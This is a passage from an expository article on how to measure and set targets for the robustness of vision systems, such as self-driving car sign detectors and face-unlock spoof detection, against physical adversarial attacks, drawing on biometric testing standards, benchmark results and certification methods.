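*ReasonBreak* (2026), which studies driving models that receive altered text instead of altered objects, uses a measure between the average and any-condition success. It subtracts the deviation that occurs without an attack, then counts a run as a success if the remaining deviation, averaged over any $w$ or more consecutive steps, exceeds a threshold. A single bad step is enough when $w = 1$, and only the overall average matters when $w$ equals the length of the run. The argument for an intermediate $w$ is that one step may be noise, while an average over the whole run can hide a short but serious failure.

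System failure is a yes-or-no outcome for each run, and the failure rate is the average over runs. The rate is therefore defined only for a given distribution of speeds, starting positions and weather, just as average success over photographs is defined only for a given distribution of viewing conditions.

### Do event measures fit only one system?

The main objection to event-level measures is that the result depends on the particular tracker, brakes and speed. Wang and colleagues' tests support this. At 35 mph with gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², the original YOLOv5 attack made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. With harder braking of 6 m/s², the car never ran the sign under any of the three settings they tried. Reporting only one of these results could make the attack look either dangerous or harmless.

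But the redesigned attack succeeded in 90 to 100% of runs under all six combinations of tracker and braking. The objection is therefore strongest for attacks of moderate strength, where small changes to the system decide the outcome. Testing attacks on several plausible systems shows which ones are this sensitive.

Frame share doesn't require choosing a tracker, but it depends on the camera's path and leaves out the order of the frames. If testers publish the result for every frame, with its time and distance, others can calculate the frame share and apply their own confirmation rules, as in the example of the two clips.

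A recording can't completely replace a driving test, because once a car brakes, its camera records different frames from those in the recording. A recording can show whether a system would have confirmed a sign in time, but not what happens after a false sign makes the car slow down, which may keep the sign in view for longer. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap between missed frames and missed stops as a reason to test on real hardware, with the car reacting to what its camera records. The confirmation rules of commercial cars are secret, so drive-by tests may be the only way to find out whether those cars would confirm a sign.

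## Setting a defence target when the attacker chooses conditions

Someone who sticks a pattern on a stop sign chooses the sign, the position of the pattern and the hours when it is on display. Chance decides the weather, the traffic and which cars come past. The car's maker chooses the cameras, the approach speed and the number of detections needed before the car reacts. A useful target for the defender treats each kind of condition according to who controls it:

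| Who controls the condition | Examples | Treatment in the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | placement, time of day, which sign | take the highest success rate |
| Chance | weather, traffic | average, weighted by probability |
| Defender | cameras, speed, repeated looks | fix at the planned setting |

### A maximum over choices of an average over chance

Let $a$ be a combination of conditions that the attacker can choose, $c$ a combination left to chance, and $d$ the defender's set-up. If the attack succeeds at a rate $s(a, c, d)$, the rate to limit is

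$$V(d) = \max_{a}\;\sum_{c} P(c \mid a, d)\; s(a, c, d)$$

The probability of the chance conditions $c$ depends on the attacker's choice $a$. For example, fog is more likely if the attacker picks a November evening. If the attacker can't choose any conditions, $V$ is the average success rate. If the attacker chooses all of them, $V$ is the success rate in the best condition for the attack. If the attacker can also choose the object, the maximum runs over patterns as well as places and times.

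Suppose a city has five junctions where an attacker could alter a sign, and a tester divides the day into four periods. That makes 20 cells, each with a success rate averaged over weather and traffic. The attack works 80% of the time at one junction at dusk, when the low sun falls on the sign, and 1% of the time in every other cell. If all cells are weighted equally, the average success rate is 4.95%.

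| What the attacker can choose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.95% |
| Time of day | 16.8% |
| Junction | 20.75% |
| Both | 80% |

A target set on the overall rate could also lead the defender to choose the wrong model. Retraining might cut the success rate in the attacker's best cell from 80% to 8% but raise it in the other 19 cells from 1% to 6%. The overall rate would rise from 4.95% to 6.1%, so a defender who looked only at the average would reject the retrained model.

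Whether a condition should be treated as chance depends partly on how long the attacker is willing to wait. Suppose the 80% success rate is an average of 95% in dry weather, which occurs four days in five, and 20% in rain. An attacker who can wait for a dry evening succeeds 95% of the time, so weather should be counted among the attacker's choices. The same is true of anything else the attacker can observe before committing, such as traffic density.

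The defender usually commits first, by installing cameras that the attacker can inspect. The best set-up is then the $d$ with the lowest $V(d)$, which may differ from the one with the lowest average. One option is to add cameras. Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, tested printed patches against three forward-facing cameras, as on a self-driving car, where the attacker has to fool all three at once. The extra cameras gave some protection against earlier attacks, but less against patches optimised for several viewpoints together. Defenders will overestimate the benefit of a second camera if they test it with patches designed for a single camera.

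A defender can also benefit from making viewing conditions unpredictable. Suppose one patch always fools a camera on the left and never one on the right, and another does the reverse. An attacker who can see where the camera is will choose the patch that works and succeed every time. If the system picks a side at random after the patch is up, either patch works half the time, because the attacker can no longer match the patch to the camera's position.

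### From a tolerated risk to a number of trials

An acceptable value for $V$ depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. To keep this at or below a tolerated risk $R$, the defender needs

$$p \;\le\; 1-(1-R)^{1/k}$$

For ten attempts and a total risk of 5%, $p$ can be at most 0.51%. The defender then has to show that the system meets this limit. The 95% bound for error-free photographs applies here too, so $n$ independent trials with no successful attack are enough once $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$. Combining the two conditions gives

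$$n \;\ge\; k\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-R)}$$

which for $R = 5\%$ is about 58.4 trials per attempt.

| Attempts the attacker gets | Highest tolerable rate per attempt | Trials needed with no successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 5 | 1.02% | 293 |
| 10 | 0.51% | 585 |
| 100 | 0.051% | 5,841 |

Limiting attempts can therefore reduce the testing needed as much as improving the model can. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry body's rules for certifying face and fingerprint recognition, limits remote face checks to five tries. It also applies the first formula to a related problem, the chance that a stranger's finger matches any of several fingers a phone's owner has enrolled.

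The 585 trials have to take place in the cell that the attacker would choose, with weather and traffic varying as they would in reality. Spread over all 20 cells, they come to about 29 each, and even with no successful attack, 29 trials only show that a cell's rate is below about 10%. The same data would support a claim of 0.5% for the average rate but give little information about the rate at the junction at dusk.

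Running 585 trials in each of the 20 cells takes 11,700 trials. If the system passes only when no attack succeeds in any cell, no further correction for the number of cells is needed, because a cell with a rate above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, even a good system is likely to fail this test. With a true rate of 0.04%, far below the limit, each cell has about an 80% chance of passing, but all 20 pass only about 1% of the time. Allowing one successful attack per cell makes good systems more likely to pass, but requires 926 trials per cell instead of 585. The FIDO Alliance expects manufacturers to aim well below its published limits because a product that only just meets a limit may fail by chance.

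### Correlated and adaptive attempts

Attempts with the same sticker on the same sign are rarely independent. Positive correlation tends to help the defender. If ten attempts always succeed or fail together, they are no more dangerous than one, and a rate of 5% per attempt would be tolerable. A defender who doesn't know the correlation can still limit the risk, because the chance of at least one success never exceeds the sum of the individual chances. Ten attempts at 0.5% each have a total risk of at most 5%, however they are related. Showing a rate of 0.5% takes 598 trials, only 13 more than showing the 0.51% that would be enough if attempts were independent.

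Correlation among the defender's own trials is a bigger problem, as it was for the frames of the filmed vase. The 585 trials need to be separate approaches on different days with different prints, rather than 585 frames from one drive.

Suppose an adaptive attacker starts with a success rate of 0.5% and learns enough from each failed attempt to raise it by half a percentage point, reaching 5% on the tenth. The chance of at least one success in the ten attempts is then 24%, compared with about 5% if the rate had stayed at 0.5%. A limit on the average cell doesn't protect against this, because the attacker may be moving from an average cell towards the worst one. Limiting the worst cell to 0.5% keeps the chance below 5% in whatever order the attacker tries the cells, provided each attempt takes place in new weather and traffic.

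That guarantee fails if a cell's success rate averages over lasting differences. For example, one printed sticker in 200 might work every time and the rest never. The cell's rate would be 0.5%, but an attacker who could test a few hundred stickers at home would probably find one that always works. The tester then has to treat the sticker as one of the attacker's choices and search for the best one too.

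### Why the worst cell looks worse than it is

A tester who photographs every cell and reports the highest success rate will usually overstate the worst-case rate. Suppose all 20 cells have a true rate of 10%, and the tester takes ten photographs in each. By chance, some cells will have more successes than others, and the highest of the 20 counts will average 3.03. The reported rate would therefore average about 30%, three times the true rate, and in nearly a quarter of such tests it would be 40% or more.

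Taking 100 photographs per cell reduces the average observed rate for the highest cell to about 16%. The bias also depends on how much the cells' true rates differ, and it is worst when no cell stands out as especially bad. In the city with one bad junction, ten photographs per cell would almost always identify the right cell, and its observed rate would average close to 80%.

The tester can avoid this bias by using one set of photographs to choose the cell and another to measure it. If the true rate were 10% in every cell, the second set would show 10% on average, whichever cell the tester picked. The final figure must exclude the first set, because including it would bring back part of the bias.

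Phone makers already have to work this way. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, the test protocol for face, iris and fingerprint unlocking, splits face tests into a calibration phase and a test phase. In calibration, the tester holds up a spoof, such as a printed photograph of the owner, moves it up, down and sideways in ten-degree steps, and tries other changes such as different lighting. The position that unlocks the phone most reliably becomes the calibrated position for that type of spoof. The tester then makes at least ten new attempts from that position for each of at least ten faces and reports the share that succeed.

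Fresh photographs correct the estimate for the chosen cell, but the tester may have chosen the wrong cell. If 19 cells have a true rate of 10% and one has 20%, a tester who takes ten photographs per cell and breaks ties at random will pick the 20% cell only about 22% of the time. The confirmed rate would then average about 12%, well below the true worst. Retesting the five or so highest cells would catch the worst one more often. Reporting the highest of the retested rates brings back some upward bias, but that bias is small with a few hundred fresh photographs per cell.

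The sample in the confirmation round needs to suit the target. With Android's minimum of 100 attempts, a measured success rate of 7% would have a 95% Wilson interval of about 3% to 14%, even if the attempts were independent. Android recommends a margin of error of five percentage points and lists 385 attempts per subject for it, or 32 hours of testing for ten subjects. The figure of 385 is based on a success rate near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. Near 7%, about 100 independent attempts would give the same margin. But attempts with one person's photograph aren't independent, so testing more people is probably a better use of the 32 hours.

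### How biometric standards score spoofs

Testers of face and fingerprint recognition have had to choose between averages and worst cases for years. Attackers on these systems can pick the type of spoof, such as a paper photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023), requires testers to rate each type separately and defines a summary figure equal to the error rate for the most successful type.

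The standard explains why with an example. Two systems are each tested 100 times against each of ten types of spoof. The first detects 90% of the spoofs overall and the second 85%, but the first misses every spoof of one type, while the second detects 85% of each type. An attacker who learns about the weak type can defeat the first system every time and the second only 15% of the time. ISO/IEC adds that the first system would be better if something prevented attackers from using that type. The two systems detect the same share of attacks when 15% of attacks use that type, so which system is better depends on how freely attackers can choose it.

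The standard takes the maximum only over spoof types at a given *attack potential*, which reflects the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. The set of choices in $V$ is restricted in the same way. For example, a target for a supermarket camera doesn't need to cover an attacker who has the resources of a film studio's make-up department.

The FIDO Alliance applies the principle by limiting how often each type of spoof may succeed. Laboratories test 14 types, six at Level A and eight at the more demanding Level B. For phones and similar devices, each type may succeed at most 15% of the time for the lower certification levels or 7% for the higher ones. For remote identity checks by face, each type may succeed at most 7% of the time, and the success rate across all types must be below 4%. The combined limit prevents a system from passing with rates near 7% on every type. If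 laboratories try each type equally often, at most seven of the 14 could reach 7%.

An early draft from 2018 was closer to a quantile metric. It required most types to succeed less than 20% of the time (five of six at Level A and three of four at Level B), and every type to stay under 50%. An attacker could therefore have chosen a type that succeeded almost half the time. The current limits are much stricter, but five independent tries at 7% still give a 30% chance of at least one success. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a limit of about 1% per try.

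Android's limits mix pooled and separate rates:

| Android class | All types together | Level A | Level B | Any single type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3, the strongest | 7% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Class 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Class 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

A phone can therefore reach the top class even if one type of spoof fools it 40% of the time, although Android strongly recommends a rate of no more than 7%. If FIDO's 14 types were tested in equal numbers, and one Level B type worked 40% of the time and the others 4%, the average would be 6.6% and the phone would pass. An attacker who knew which type to use would succeed at six times the average rate. Android (2025) lists no changes to the rules for biometric sensors in Android 16.

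Critics have called these limits too loose. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*, they thought a system should stop all but about 1% of spoofs to be called strong. The calculation above gives the same figure for an attacker with five tries and a tolerated total success rate of 5%. A limit of 7% is much easier to justify if the attacker gets only one try before the owner notices that the phone is missing.

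Testers of adversarial objects could also copy Android's rule for excluding invalid attacks, which counts a spoof only if it would pass as the real person with the spoof detector switched off. Without this rule, a laboratory could make a phone look secure by including many spoofs that had no chance of working. Testers of patches could similarly check first that each patch fools an undefended model under good conditions. Including weak attacks lowers the average success rate but doesn't change the highest rate.

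The comparison is limited because spoof types are at least listed in advance, while an optimiser can produce a new adversarial pattern for each defence. ISO/IEC warns that error rates for one set of spoofs don't carry over to another and that different laboratories may get different results. Android's face test covers only likenesses of the owner, so passing it is not evidence of resistance to adversarial objects. It leaves out attacks that use other patterns or LEDs, which the protocol describes as unproven against depth-sensing cameras but possible in principle.

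### Does training for the worst case also reduce random failures?

A defender may have to limit both deliberate attacks and random failures. PRBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests how well training for one protects against the other. It covers 229 models, ten network designs and seven datasets, using small changes to pixels instead of changes of view. Adversarial training usually improved accuracy both against attacks and under random noise, but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. Methods designed only for random noise kept more of that accuracy but gave almost no protection against strong attacks.

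The table shows results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. "Meets tolerance" is quantile accuracy at a tolerance of 1%, which Zhang and colleagues compute only among pictures that the model classifies correctly when unaltered. The last column is that figure multiplied by the accuracy on unaltered pictures, which gives the share of all pictures that meet the tolerance.

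| Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Meets tolerance, of pictures read correctly | Meets tolerance, of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Random noise added | 94.2% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 44.8% | 98.1% | 85.9% |

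Among pictures classified correctly, both adversarially trained models are clearly ahead. Among all pictures, PGD falls three points behind standard training, and adding random noise does best. Part of the apparent gain in the first comparison comes from the denominator, which excludes the most fragile pictures if a model already misclassifies them without noise.

Zhang and colleagues exclude misread pictures from their denominator, arguing that a model deserves no credit for being consistently wrong. That is a good reason to leave those pictures out of the numerator but a weaker one for leaving them out of the denominator, since people who rely on the model also suffer from the pictures it misreads every time.

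Stronger noise favours adversarial training on either measure. With noise four times as large, multiplying the share of unaltered pictures classified correctly by the average share of perturbations those pictures survived gives 80% for adversarial training with PGD, 66% for noise training and 45% for standard training. The claim that adversarial training automatically protects against random failures therefore holds fairly well when conditions may be rougher than expected, but poorly when the noise is mild and accuracy matters most.

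Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random failures. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a defender can't leave out the attack target, because consistency under noise brings no protection against attack, even though protection against attack tends to bring consistency under noise. The defender also needs a minimum for ordinary accuracy, stated as a share of all pictures. These results don't show that the same trade-offs hold for angle, distance and light.

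As with rotations, a worst-case target is only as demanding as the search used to find the worst case. The model trained on conditional value at risk still classified 33% of pictures correctly under a common 20-step attack, but none under AutoAttack.

### Certificates over a range of conditions

Testing a few angles doesn't show how the model behaves at the angles between them. A *certificate* is a proof that the model gives the same answer for every value in a range, such as every change of brightness up to some limit. Each certificate applies only to one picture and one mathematically defined change.

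*Randomised smoothing* is a way to get such proofs for large networks. The system makes many copies of the picture, shifts the brightness of each by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and outputs the most common label. If that label would win on a share $p$ of all possible copies, and $p$ is above one half, the answer cannot change for any brightness shift smaller than

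$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The proof works because brightening the picture only slides the bell curve along. Two bell curves that lie close together overlap so much that the winning label can't lose its majority.

With $\sigma$ equal to 20 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 and $p = 95\%$, the certificate covers shifts of up to about 33 steps. The system estimates $p$ from a sample, so the arithmetic used for the 585 trials applies here too. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, $p$ is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the certificate covers shifts of up to about 49 steps. Covering larger shifts requires more copies or a larger $\sigma$, but a larger $\sigma$ makes the copies harder to read. Rotation needs an extra allowance because turning a digital picture twice blurs it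 slightly more than turning it once by the total angle.

A certificate of this kind doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, so researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of pictures whose answer is both correct and certified. The guarantee applies to the voting system, not to the original network. Each decision requires running the network hundreds or thousands of times, which might take too long in a moving car.

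*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) uses smoothing to extend certificates to changes in a picture's content, which have no simple formula. For tests on photographs of faces, the paper reports certified accuracy, how often the system abstains and the size of the range it certifies. All three figures matter because a system can certify a larger share of its answers by abstaining on difficult pictures or by certifying a smaller range for each answer.

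*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to describe changes in colour, style, texture and background. For each picture, it finds the intervals of change over which the model's answer provably stays the same, and compares them with the results of sampled changes. The work relies partly on looking at examples, because there is no standard measure of how much a picture has changed in a quality such as roundness. That makes the certificate hard to convert into a defence target. A road authority could set a limit on rotation, such as 30 degrees, but would have trouble deciding how much "rounder" a sign can plausibly look.

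Much other work improves robustness without any guarantee. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains traffic-sign classifiers with a learned model that turns night-time pictures into realistic daytime ones. Ordinary classifiers were right about half the time after the brightness changed, and the new training improved on them by 10 to 20%. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) shows a model that mistakes a rotated milk can for a cocktail shaker, and a training method that corrects the error. Both results are evidence only about the pictures tested, so an attacker might still find an angle or light level at which the improved models fail.

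The main limitation of certificates for adversarial objects is that the certified change differs from the real one. A certificate for a clean sign covers an attacker who turns the sign but not one who also puts a sticker on it. A certificate computed from a photograph of the altered sign covers only that sticker. Neither accounts for glare, overexposure or a wet lens unless the mathematics includes them. In terms of $V$, a certificate can replace a search over one or two of the attacker's choices, and testing has to cover the rest.

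### Are worst-case targets too costly?

The first argument against worst-case targets is that meeting them lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In the PRBench results, adversarial training with PGD raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 5.2% to 16.2% and lowered the error rate under attack from 100% to 53.7%. If all errors do equal harm, this training reduces total harm only when more than about 19% of pictures are attacks. Almost no road or building entrance has attacks that often.

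If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the defence reduces total harm once attacks exceed 0.24% of pictures. A ratio that high is plausible where an attacker can choose the moment of greatest damage, and much less plausible where the worst outcome is a mislabelled photograph. The share of attacks may also rise after a weakness becomes public, so a low share in the past is weak evidence that a defence isn't needed.

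Training a model to resist attacks doesn't have to reduce its accuracy, as worst-of-10 training on ImageNet showed. The large losses come mainly from training against changes to individual pixels, and an attacker with a printed sign can't control individual pixels precisely.

Testing also takes work. ISO/IEC says that a tester could define tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint from known materials, and that a proper statistical test would take hundreds of thousands of trials but its results wouldn't cover the next new material. The standard also argues that assuming the best possible attacker can reduce testing. If the tester always uses the highest-quality spoofs, the poorer ones don't need to be measured, and the result is a guaranteed minimum detection rate for that set. Similarly, searching the 20 cells for the worst few and running 585 trials in each of those takes far less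 work than running 585 in all 20.

A target that covers every imaginable condition can't distinguish between systems, because any camera fails in thick enough fog and the worst-case attack success rate is therefore 100% for all of them. Averaging over the conditions left to chance removes much of this problem, because thick fog then counts only as often as it occurs. Limiting the attacker to realistic choices removes most of the rest. Both steps require judgement, and a defender could abuse this by declaring an awkward condition unrealistic. Writing down the attacker's options before testing makes that harder.

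Some systems, such as face scanners, could meet a strict attack target by rejecting everyone. The FIDO Alliance prevents this by also limiting wrongful rejections of real users to 5 or 7%, and by requiring the manufacturer to fix the acceptance threshold for the tests. A target for road signs needs a similar limit, such as one on how often the car brakes for signs that aren't there.

The easiest way to meet a worst-case target may be to change the physical site instead of the model. In the city with one bad junction, a sunshade or a repositioned sign that cut the attack's success rate at dusk from 80% to 5% would lower the attacker's best option to 5% and the overall success rate to 1.2%, without reducing accuracy anywhere else.
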